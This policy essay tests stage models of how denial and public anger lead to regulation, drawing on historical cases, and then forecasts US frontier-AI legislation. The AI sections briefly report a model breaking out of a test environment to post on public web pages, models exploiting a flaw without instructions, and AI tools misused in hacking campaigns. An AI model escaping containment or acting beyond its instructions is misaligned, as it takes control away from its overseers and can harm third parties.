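In the stage model, official dismissal comes first, then the public trigger, then the rule. Only three of the thirteen rows have dates in that order: Minamata, Three Mile Island and Fukushima in Japan. Even these fit imperfectly, because Minamata's law came after the pollution had stopped, and American regulators had neglected the warnings about reactors more than denied them. The CFC row would also fit if we counted the ozone hole as the trigger, and the German row would fit if we counted the 2011 vote, instead of the 2002 law, as the rule.

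Denial is the part of the model that fits the cases least often. In five rows, no authority clearly dismissed the danger. In four others (London, lead, CFCs and social media in Britain), officials dismissed it only after the public had heard about it. This is unsurprising, because officials rarely need to deny a danger that nobody is asking them about. Counting companies' denials would improve the fit only slightly. Grünenthal resisted Lenz's warning before the newspapers reported it, but Ethyl, DuPont and Meta were mostly responding to alarm that had already begun.

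Cohen's types of denial do not follow the expected order either, because in London and at Minamata, governments first declined to act and only later questioned the cause.

Public anger did not reliably predict whether reform would follow. The fishermen's riot of 1959 and the alarm over leaded petrol in 1924 led to no national rule, and Congress passed no privacy law after Cambridge Analytica. London's smog caused less public distress than a flood that killed far fewer people, yet Parliament legislated within four years. In Britain, the fiercest campaign over thalidomide began after the reform.

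### What made governments fast or slow

Writers on these cases often give six reasons why a government acted quickly or slowly. Each reason fits at least one of the cases and conflicts with at least one other.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths or injuries speed action | Thalidomide: Congress legislated within three months of the story becoming national news | Minamata: patients had convulsions and died, and the law took fourteen years |
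| Sympathetic victims speed action | Social media in Britain: ministers published plans three months after Molly Russell's father spoke to the BBC | CFCs: governments signed a treaty before anyone could name a victim |
| A clear cause speeds action | Lead: nobody in the 1920s could link exhaust fumes to a particular illness, and the federal limit took 49 years | Social media in Australia: Parliament passed a ban while researchers still disagreed about causation |
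| A ready bill speeds action | Thalidomide: Senator Kefauver already had one | Social media in the US: the Senate passed a bill by 91 votes to 3 and the House never voted on it |
| Available substitutes speed action | CFCs in spray cans: other propellants were cheap, and a US ban came in under four years | London: smokeless fuel was short and millions of grates could not burn it, but Parliament acted anyway |
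| Concentrated industry opposition slows action | Lead: a few large companies owned the product and paid for the research | Thalidomide: the world's largest drug industry could not stop the American law |

The table shows that none of the six conditions is both necessary and sufficient. We cannot tell from it which condition matters most, because with only seven cases, almost any combination of conditions can be made to fit.

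Action followed a trigger most reliably when legislators or officials already had a proposal, as they did in the American thalidomide case, in Germany and, with smokeless zones, in London. Existing legal powers also mattered, though less obviously. In 1973 the EPA had a power over leaded petrol that the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. But such powers help only if officials use them, and Japanese officials declined to use the Food Sanitation Act, which was available throughout the Minamata disaster.

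The laws passed fastest did not work better than the slower ones. Four of the rules came within six months of a trigger: the first steamboat law of 1838, the American drug amendments, Germany's restored nuclear deadline and Australia's ban. There is no good evidence that any of them greatly reduced the harm that prompted it. The steamboat law had no measurable effect, the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market, Germany's reactors had injured nobody, and most Australian children stayed on social media. The two laws with the clearest benefits, on lead and CFCs, came long after the first warnings. They may have worked better partly because scientists had used the time to measure the harm and companies had developed alternatives. Four cases are too few to conclude that haste was the problem, and the drug amendments did improve medicines in other ways.

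### How the theories fare

Kingdon's idea of a policy window explains these cases better than the stage model does. A substantial law written from scratch would count against his theory, and Australia came closest to writing one. It had no bill waiting when the newspaper campaign began, but it was copying an idea that was circulating elsewhere. The theory is less helpful in explaining why the votes appear when they do.

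Downs predicted that attention would fade while most of the harm remained. This happened with Minamata after 1959, with lead after 1926 and with CFCs after the American ban on aerosols. But all three problems later returned to the political agenda, which his account leaves out. A second outbreak in Niigata brought back Minamata, a broader campaign for clean air brought back lead, and a hole in the ozone layer brought back CFCs. Thalidomide is a poor test of his prediction because the harm ended soon after the public heard of it.

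Peters and Hogwood found that the US federal government created and reorganised agencies most often when public concern peaked or just afterwards. Governments do seem to respond while people still care, but a new agency does not necessarily reduce harm. The federal response to the Bayway deaths was over within fifteen months, and exposure to lead then grew for decades.

Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He explains why some disasters matter more than others largely by whether people are organised to press for change. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers presses for stronger buildings, while hurricanes have had fewer such advocates. His explanation fits Germany, where a movement that had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s was ready to use the Fukushima accident, 9,000 km away. It also fits Minamata, where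 the first victims were poor, isolated and ashamed of their illness.

The American drug law of 1938 followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, and it is a standard example of tragedy producing reform. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the case to re-examine what it calls a commonplace among scholars, that new regulatory laws follow crises. The paper points out that the supposed crises include books such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, sudden disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and slow epidemics. If all of these count, it will be hard to find a law that did not follow a crisis.

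The tragedy affected when the 1938 law passed and what it said about drugs, but it did not create the campaign for a law. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but Congress had stalled, and that the deaths "hastened final enactment". The deaths also led Congress to add a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it.

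### A larger set of missed warnings

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies on this question, in 2001 and 2013. For the first, it asked experts on 14 hazards, including asbestos, fisheries and mad cow disease, when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what resulted and what others could learn. *Twelve late lessons*, that volume's concluding chapter, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was usually many years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. A median of thirteen years is therefore not unusually slow, particularly since it covers only the time to the first binding rule.

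The 2001 volume gives two main reasons for the delay. One is that nobody looked for the evidence. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and reassured the public that there was no evidence that cows passed it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually found that cows did pass it on. In 1967, a British committee recommended that scientists investigate whether antibiotics in farm animals were creating resistant bacteria, but the follow-up did not happen until the 1990s. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 also recommended further research, which was delayed too.

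The other reason is political. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the first volume, which says that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Minamata supports this, because the health ministry accepted that the fish were dangerous and still refused to ban them. For CFCs and lead, though, the missing information was itself a serious obstacle.

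In the second volume, the European Environment Agency adds that harms tend to look worse as research continues. Doctors identified asbestosis in the early twentieth century, and linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another cancer, in 1960. Research on lead and methylmercury followed a similar course. This pattern is a good reason to distrust early estimates of a proven harm, but it isn't evidence about warnings that researchers later withdrew.

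The agency also argues that ignoring a real danger is worse than restricting something harmless. Research will eventually show that a restriction was unnecessary, and the government can then lift it, but the damage from a real danger may be permanent. This argument assumes that caution does little damage while it lasts. It is persuasive for chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but much less so for Germany's reactors, because their owners had begun dismantling them by the time politicians had second thoughts, and nobody can reverse the deaths from coal smoke.

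The usual objection to early action is its cost, which the European Environment Agency says interested parties tend to exaggerate. The best-known test is a 2000 study by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, who compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, most of them American. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three. However, much of the error arose because the rules achieved less than planned, so their benefits may have been overestimated too. Among the seven cases, the industry warned that the lead rule would close 50 refineries, and it closed one. By contrast, the American drug amendments roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which few of their supporters had expected.

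The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", meaning sound warnings that governments ignored. The cases are therefore good evidence on why governments respond late to real dangers, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings turn out to be right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that governments often regulate imaginary risks. To check this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's 2013 volume,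 defines high confidence as a probability of at least 67%.

Their full list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk created or threatened another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Critics had listed ozone loss and mercury in fish as false alarms, but both were real. Still, the count does not fully support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced". Of the 45 regulated cases that have been decided, four were false alarms, or about 9%. If half of the undecided risks turned out to be imaginary, and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20.

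Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria can class an unproven risk as "real". He says the team sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as a proven cause. The list gives his criticism some support, because it classes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk.

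The categories also hide the kind of mistake that did the most damage in the seven cases. The review classes nuclear power as a case where critics considered too few risks, because they left out waste and cost. Germany's exit from nuclear power would probably belong among the trade-offs between risks, since reactor accidents are possible and coal smoke kills people. It would then not count as a false alarm, although it probably caused hundreds of deaths a year. There can therefore be few false alarms and still a good deal of harmful regulation.

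One of the four genuine false alarms is a useful test of the stage model. In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. His decision took two months, faster than the response to any of the seven harms, and came without officials first denying the danger or an angry public demanding action. Doctors vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December when the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare nerve disease.

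But he was not obviously foolish. As far as scientists knew, every earlier new strain had led to an epidemic, and waiting would have left too little time to distribute a vaccine. The committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared.

The list also includes a warning that officials rightly dismissed, which none of the seven cases does. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Parents were alarmed, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. Large studies later found no link, and ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for the claim. In the stage model's terms, denial and anger rightly led to no reform.

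### Why the pattern looks stronger than it is

A list of proven harms that ended in reform leaves out cases like the vaccine scare, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 30 are sound and 70 are mistaken, and officials reject four-fifths of each group, or 24 sound warnings and 56 mistaken ones. Of the 24 rejected sound warnings, 12 later provoke public anger, and six of those lead to a reform. Officials accept the other six sound warnings, and two of those lead to a reform without any public anger.

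The pattern looks stronger in hindsight than it does during the denial stage, when people do not yet know which warnings are sound. Of the eight proven harms that ended in reform, six (75%) went through denial, anger and reform. But of the 80 warnings that officials dismissed, only six (7.5%) ended in a justified reform. Even when a dismissed warning is known to be sound, the chance that it ends this way is only six in 24 (25%).

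Both percentages come from the same hypothetical world. The first is about how reforms usually began, and the second is about what usually follows a denial. Wilson's and West's examples are evidence about how reforms began, but people use them to judge what usually follows a denial. Nobody has the data to calculate the real figures, because most failed warnings leave few records.

### Whether fear makes bad law

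Some scholars accept that alarm leads to legislation but think the alarm is often excessive. In a 1999 article, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that fear of a risk can reinforce itself. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, so news coverage makes the danger seem more common, and the resulting concern leads to more coverage. Others join in because they assume that so many worried people must know something, or because doubting the danger in public seems callous. Politicians then respond to fear that comes more from publicity than from evidence.

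Germany after Fukushima fits this account well, because the accident revealed little about German reactors. Australia's ban may fit it too. But Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism can also work in reverse. At Minamata, social pressure led families to hide their symptoms, which made the danger look smaller than it was. The theory explains why public fear may not match the danger, but in these seven cases the public underestimated the danger at least as often as it exaggerated it.

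The two sides sometimes disagree about the same events. Kuran and Sunstein's leading example of exaggerated fear is Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump. Residents' protests there led to an evacuation and a federal clean-up law. Hansen and Tickner classify Love Canal as a real risk. Both may be right, since the chemicals were dangerous and nobody established how many people they had made ill.

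In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) proposes another stage model, in which new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the legislation usually does more harm than good, mainly because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and agencies find outdated rules hard to change. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for injuries, contract and criminal law, which courts can apply to new inventions as they appear, though he accepts that a new statute is sometimes sensible.

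Some of this matches the historical record. The four quick laws gained little from being passed quickly, and the 1962 drug amendments made medicines scarcer. General law also helped. Japanese courts awarded the Minamata victims far better compensation than the government had obtained for them, and American states used ordinary consumer protection statutes against Meta.

But the courts did not help at Minamata until seventeen years after researchers had suspected the factory, and by then the pollution had stopped. A lawsuit needs an injured person who can identify whoever caused the injury. Nobody could have sued over the ozone layer in 1987, because the victims were mostly future cancer patients and the gases came from all over the world. A Londoner with bronchitis could not sue millions of households. No parent could prove that lead had lowered their own child's scores, even though Needleman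 could show that it lowered children's average scores. Steamboat passengers rarely sued even after Congress made it easier in 1838, though their injuries had an obvious cause. General law works best when harm is sudden and traceable, and four of the seven harms (smog, lead, CFCs and the effects of social media) were mostly neither.

Dickinson's examples also have the opposite bias from Wilson's. He cites novels, comic books, film, radio and video games, which frightened people but mostly turned out to be harmless. Such examples make fear look foolish and the law hasty, whereas a history of poisons makes fear look justified and the law slow. Both patterns are real, but which one applies to a new technology depends on whether it is dangerous, and people usually disagree about that.

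## Whether the pattern predicts how governments will respond to AI

The historical cases suggest that Congress will act on data centres, chatbots and chip exports before it does much to prevent frontier AI from escaping human control. They are less useful for predicting whether it will ever address loss of control. Some people who use history to predict AI policy expect public anger to lead to regulation. Others expect little to change even after a disaster. A third group thinks no past harm resembles AI, because the first serious AI failure could be too severe to recover from.

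### Whether anger about data centres helps

West predicted for Brookings that a backlash would bring new oversight. The backlash came within eighteen months, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI.

His argument assumes that people are angry about the thing that needs regulating. The problems he listed were mostly privacy, bias, cyberattacks and false answers, but voters in November worried about water, electricity, land and noise, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Legislators can deal with all of the voters' concerns without asking how a company tests its models, and the electricity bill the Senate took up in November does roughly that.

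Anger about data centres could still lead to rules on frontier AI through the people it helped to elect. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counts at least 47 winning candidates for Congress, about 9% of its members, who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres. Some new members want to go much further. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence, a new House member from Michigan who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. A federal moratorium would slow the training of new models, but companies could build data centres abroad, and it would not require them to test their models.

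A sponsor could also combine the two issues in one bill. Mixed motives have helped before. Some of the Conservatives who supported clean air in London wanted to weaken the miners' union, and Kefauver's inquiry into drug prices produced the American rule that drugs must work. But Kefauver lost most of his price provisions in the bargaining, and legislators could drop frontier safety in the same way. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. According to AP's summary, that framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Such a bill would address many of the voters' complaints but leave out loss of control.

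### Rules that do not wait for harm

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern advanced AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers should also consider harms that have not yet happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode.

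An international scientific report on AI safety uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem governments face. If a government acts on thin evidence, its measures may be useless, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. One proposal is to pass rules that produce evidence. Companies would have to publish more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models, and the law would protect employees who raise safety concerns.

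The history of leaded petrol supports this approach, because no law required anyone to do the follow-up research that the 1926 committee wanted. But the approach has limits, because information reduces harm only if somebody with power has a reason to use it. In Minamata, the prefecture knew how much mercury was in fishermen's hair and did not tell them.

Like Wilson's examples, the Californian ones lean towards companies that hid something. Two of the three main case studies, on tobacco and energy, describe industries that knew of a danger and misled the public about it. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and they add short examples of regulation that went well, such as seat belts and building codes. A list that included Germany's reactor closures would have supported a more cautious conclusion. But a reporting rule is much easier to reverse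 than a reactor closure, and if it proves pointless, companies will have wasted some time on paperwork.

California adopted several of these ideas in SB 53 about three months after the report appeared, before any AI disaster. The stage model does not account for a law passed before a disaster. Still, SB 53 does not let the state stop a dangerous AI model, and rules like these are easier to pass partly because they restrict so little.

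### What COVID-19 suggests

The most discouraging argument about warning shots concerns gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Few scientists do the riskiest of these experiments, and there is little money in them. The argument is that if governments could not restrict them after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, they are unlikely to restrict AI, which is worth trillions of dollars and whose worst dangers are harder to explain. People began making this argument early in the pandemic, and by 2022 there was still no general ban on gain-of-function research.

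This is a strong argument because almost every difference between the two cases should make gain-of-function research easier to regulate. Its weak point is the assumption that COVID-19 was a clear warning about laboratories, since scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from one. In 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents, including some with anthrax and bird flu. Nobody died, but the cause was undisputed, and that October the government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments until 2017. After COVID-19, a comparable step took until May 2025, when President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The accidents therefore led to a restriction faster than the pandemic did, even though they killed nobody.

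One reply to the argument is that governments can be bad at one task and good at another. The same governments that did little about risky research paid for vaccines that regulators authorised within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. This is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that governments find it easier to buy things than to forbid them. Another reply is that officials take AI more seriously because they see it as a matter of national security. The Trump administration's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are some evidence for this, because officials acted within days of learning about a weakness.

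A different reply is that a warning shot can be useful even if no government reacts. Engineers can study a real AI failure to learn how to prevent the next one, as air accident investigators do with crashes. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August 2026 after studying their own incidents. But aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas an AI company that pauses by choice has to worry about competitors that keep training.

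International agreements are harder still, because no legislature can outvote a reluctant country. The best example of a quick agreement came after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. The fallout had crossed many borders, and everyone knew where it came from. Negotiators could also start from guidelines on both subjects already published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged.

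Other shocks lacked at least one of these conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and led to no treaty. Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. COVID-19 reached every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over the cause and who would share vaccines. They adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. Even the Chernobyl conventions dealt with the easier part of the problem, and governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

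The attack on Hugging Face most resembles Three Mile Island, because it frightened officials without doing serious damage in other countries. AI also has no international agency with inspectors and a long record of working with both the United States and China. Four or five cases can't establish a rule, but an AI accident probably wouldn't produce a treaty as quickly as Chernobyl did.

### Incidents that few people noticed

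Some people who worry about AI say their best hope is a small disaster that prompts governments to act. Critics within the same movement object that hoping for one is callous and that it probably wouldn't have that effect. If an AI agent brought down a payment network for two days, for example, the bank might blame a software update, the supplier might blame the bank, and some customers might suspect Russia. Most people might lose interest before investigators identified the agent. Because the worst did not happen, anyone who already doubts the danger could also treat the disaster as proof that the safeguards work.

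There is recent evidence for this view. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists incidents from the nine months before OpenAI's disclosure that drew little official response:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services.
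- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The response to OpenAI's disclosure in July was very different. By 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records.

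The essay suggests that presentation made much of the difference. OpenAI announced the incident itself and stressed its importance, whereas the details of the Mexican attack came from little-known security firms. That is plausible, but the incidents also differed in substance. People directed the Mexican attack, while OpenAI's models acted without instructions and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The earlier incidents may also have had a delayed effect, by preparing officials to take the OpenAI incident seriously.

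Older cases partly support the critics. Cats in Minamata had convulsions for about three years before doctors reported the disease in humans, and the warning from a stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. But warning shots can help. Kefauver's bill seemed dead until newspapers reported on thalidomide. It makes sense to write a bill and find the votes for it before an accident, whether or not one comes.

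### When one failure could be final

A more basic objection is that poisons and smoke are the wrong comparison for AI. Politicians could wait for a smog to kill people because they could legislate afterwards and were unlikely to be among the dead. If an AI system could kill everyone, and might do so without a smaller accident first, even a selfish politician has no reason to wait. On this view, leaders who understand the danger will treat it like an approaching war and will not need an accident to prompt them to act.

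The objection is right that history cannot reassure anyone about AI. The historical record includes only harms that people survived and could study, so it would contain no failures that no one survived, however likely they were. The optimistic part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that leaders will believe the danger is real and will hold back as a result.

Nuclear weapons are the closest test of that assumption. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. The American government eventually responded by building one. In 1946 both the United States and the Soviet Union proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on inspections or on who should give up what first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The first treaty limiting tests came in 1963, after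 the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders on both sides understood the danger of the weapon early, but they raced anyway because they were more afraid of the other side having it.

Sputnik shows how quickly a shock can speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957. Although it injured nobody, President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA less than ten months later, and in September 1958 he signed another that provided federal money for science and language teaching. Only a few of the safety laws in the historical cases came as fast. Many Americans took the satellite as proof that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

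Governments can see an AI incident as a sign of danger or of a capability they want. An agent that breaks into a company's computer systems without being told to is dangerous, but a military would also like to have that ability first. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, meaning that American companies should compete harder. A serious incident might therefore slow AI development in the United States if the model were American, but speed it up if the model were Chinese.

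### AI and the conditions for speed

**Visible victims.** The families who sued over chatbots are easy to sympathise with, and California legislated quickly. Frontier AI has no comparable victims. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed did not cause widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The comparison comes from a draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

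Attributing harm is easier for AI than it was for smog or lead, because AI systems leave detailed logs. But the developer usually holds them, as Chisso held the results of its cat experiments. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but companies face no penalty for ignoring a request of this kind.

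Congress already has plenty of AI bills ready. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. AP reports that by December there was still no agreement on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether it should override state laws. Having too many proposals can be almost as bad as having none, because supporters may each hold out for their own.

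How much substitutes matter depends on the rule. A company can keep selling a model that must be audited, but a ban on training more capable models would make it give up a product that has no equivalent, as if governments had banned CFCs before anyone had another coolant. Bills that require audits therefore have much better prospects than bans.

**Rivalry with China.** None of the seven historical harms involved a technology that two great powers were competing to develop for military use. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders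 agree on human control of military SI*). On the same trip Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Rivalry with China does make one kind of rule easier to pass. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Such limits might slow Chinese developers, but they do nothing to make American models safer.

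Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on the midterms, according to Mother Jones, but most of the candidates and causes that the industry backed against data-centre limits did badly. Spending may have more influence in legislative committees, where few voters are watching. Companies can also have reasons to want a federal law, as American CFC makers came to want an international limit. AI companies face a growing number of different state laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The industry could therefore come to support a federal bill, though probably one weaker than some states' existing laws.

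### The timing problem

London's smoke was much the same in 1956 as in 1952, so a law that took 43 months still fitted the problem. AI changes faster. One common measure of its progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubled every four months, it would grow about 1,700-fold in 43 months. Models that were limited to one working day's work at the time of an accident would be followed by models that could do almost seven years' work by the time a law passed.

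In the fastest historical case, Congress passed the American drug law 87 days after thalidomide became national news. The length would grow by only about 60% in that time. The table compares several delays, and the last column shows what happens if progress is half as fast.

| Delay | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide in the US, trigger to law | 2.9 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
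| EU AI Act, first warning to law | 14.7 | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| EU AI Act, law to the power to fine developers | 25.7 | 85 times | 9 times |
| London's smog, trigger to law | 43 | 1,700 times | 41 times |
| Median trigger lag in the historical cases | 50 | 6,200 times | 79 times |

The European Union wrote its law quickly, but gaining the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models took longer than passing them. Legislators can lose the time they save by acting quickly if the rules take years to come into force.

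The trend in these figures may not continue for four years. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it, while AI systems that help to build their successors could speed it up. Most of the tasks in such tests are in software, and many jobs require success more than half the time. Most importantly, a model that can do tasks 1,700 times as long is not 1,700 times as dangerous, because task length does not measure danger. The risk may instead jump when models learn one particular skill, such as breaking out of a test environment.

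A law can stay useful as models improve. A duty to test every new model before release applies to the models of 2030 as well as those of 2026. Fixed numbers go out of date sooner, so the AI Act lets the European Commission change the amount of computing above which a model is presumed to be risky. The Montreal Protocol shows how useful such a power can be, since governments turned its first cuts into a phase-out within five years. For a technology that changes quickly, an early law that officials can tighten is probably more useful than a better law passed three years later.

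### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The historical lags give a rough starting point for a forecast. If the trigger was OpenAI's admission of 21 July 2026, the end of 2027 is about 17 months after the trigger and the end of 2028 about 29 months after. Of the twelve historical rows in which a rule could have followed the trigger, three had a binding rule within 17 months and four within 29. That suggests about a one in four chance of a binding rule by the end of 2027 and a one in three chance by the end of 2028.

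These odds are probably too high for a federal law on frontier AI, because they are based on historical cases that nearly all ended in some rule. One of the quick rules, on emergency planning after Three Mile Island, came from an agency that already had the power to make it. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. But an October survey found that 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, and National Law Review suggests that Republicans might reconsider their resistance after such a poor election.

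The companies that signed the White House accord face the earliest deadlines. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they miss these dates without consequences, it will be harder to argue that voluntary promises are enough.

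In the table, a "frontier law" means an act of Congress that lets an agency or a court penalise a developer for failing to test, report on or control its most capable models. Limits on chip exports and electricity prices do not count.

| Position | By 31 December 2027 | By 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash brings regulation | Both chambers pass a frontier law | A frontier law is in force |
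| Anger about data centres stays separate | Congress passes a law on data centres' electricity costs, with no duties for frontier developers | There is still no frontier law, although more towns restrict data centres |
| Early rules produce useful evidence | California publishes a first summary of the incidents reported under SB 53 | A state or federal regulator tightens a rule and cites reported incidents as the reason |
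| Warning shots change little | There is no frontier law, even if another incident as serious as July's occurs | The same |
| Warning shots help only those who have prepared | Any frontier law passed within six months of a new incident comes mostly from a bill introduced before it | The same |
| Leaders treat a final danger like a war | The United States and China sign a written agreement to limit some frontier AI development | Each side lets the other, or a third party, check that it is complying |
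| Shocks speed up the race | Congress tightens chip exports and passes no frontier law | Congress overrides some state safety laws and gives competition with China as a reason |

Some results would be hard to interpret. If no frontier law passes and no serious incident occurs, people who expect a backlash can say it needs more time, and the view that warning shots change little would remain untested. A frontier law attached to the annual defence bill would be weak evidence of public anger, since many members would be voting mainly for the military budget. A serious incident in the first half of 2027 would be a much better test, because the new Congress would then have both worried voters and several finished bills. If Congress still passed no frontier law by the end of that year, the case for expecting backlash to bring regulation would be much weaker.
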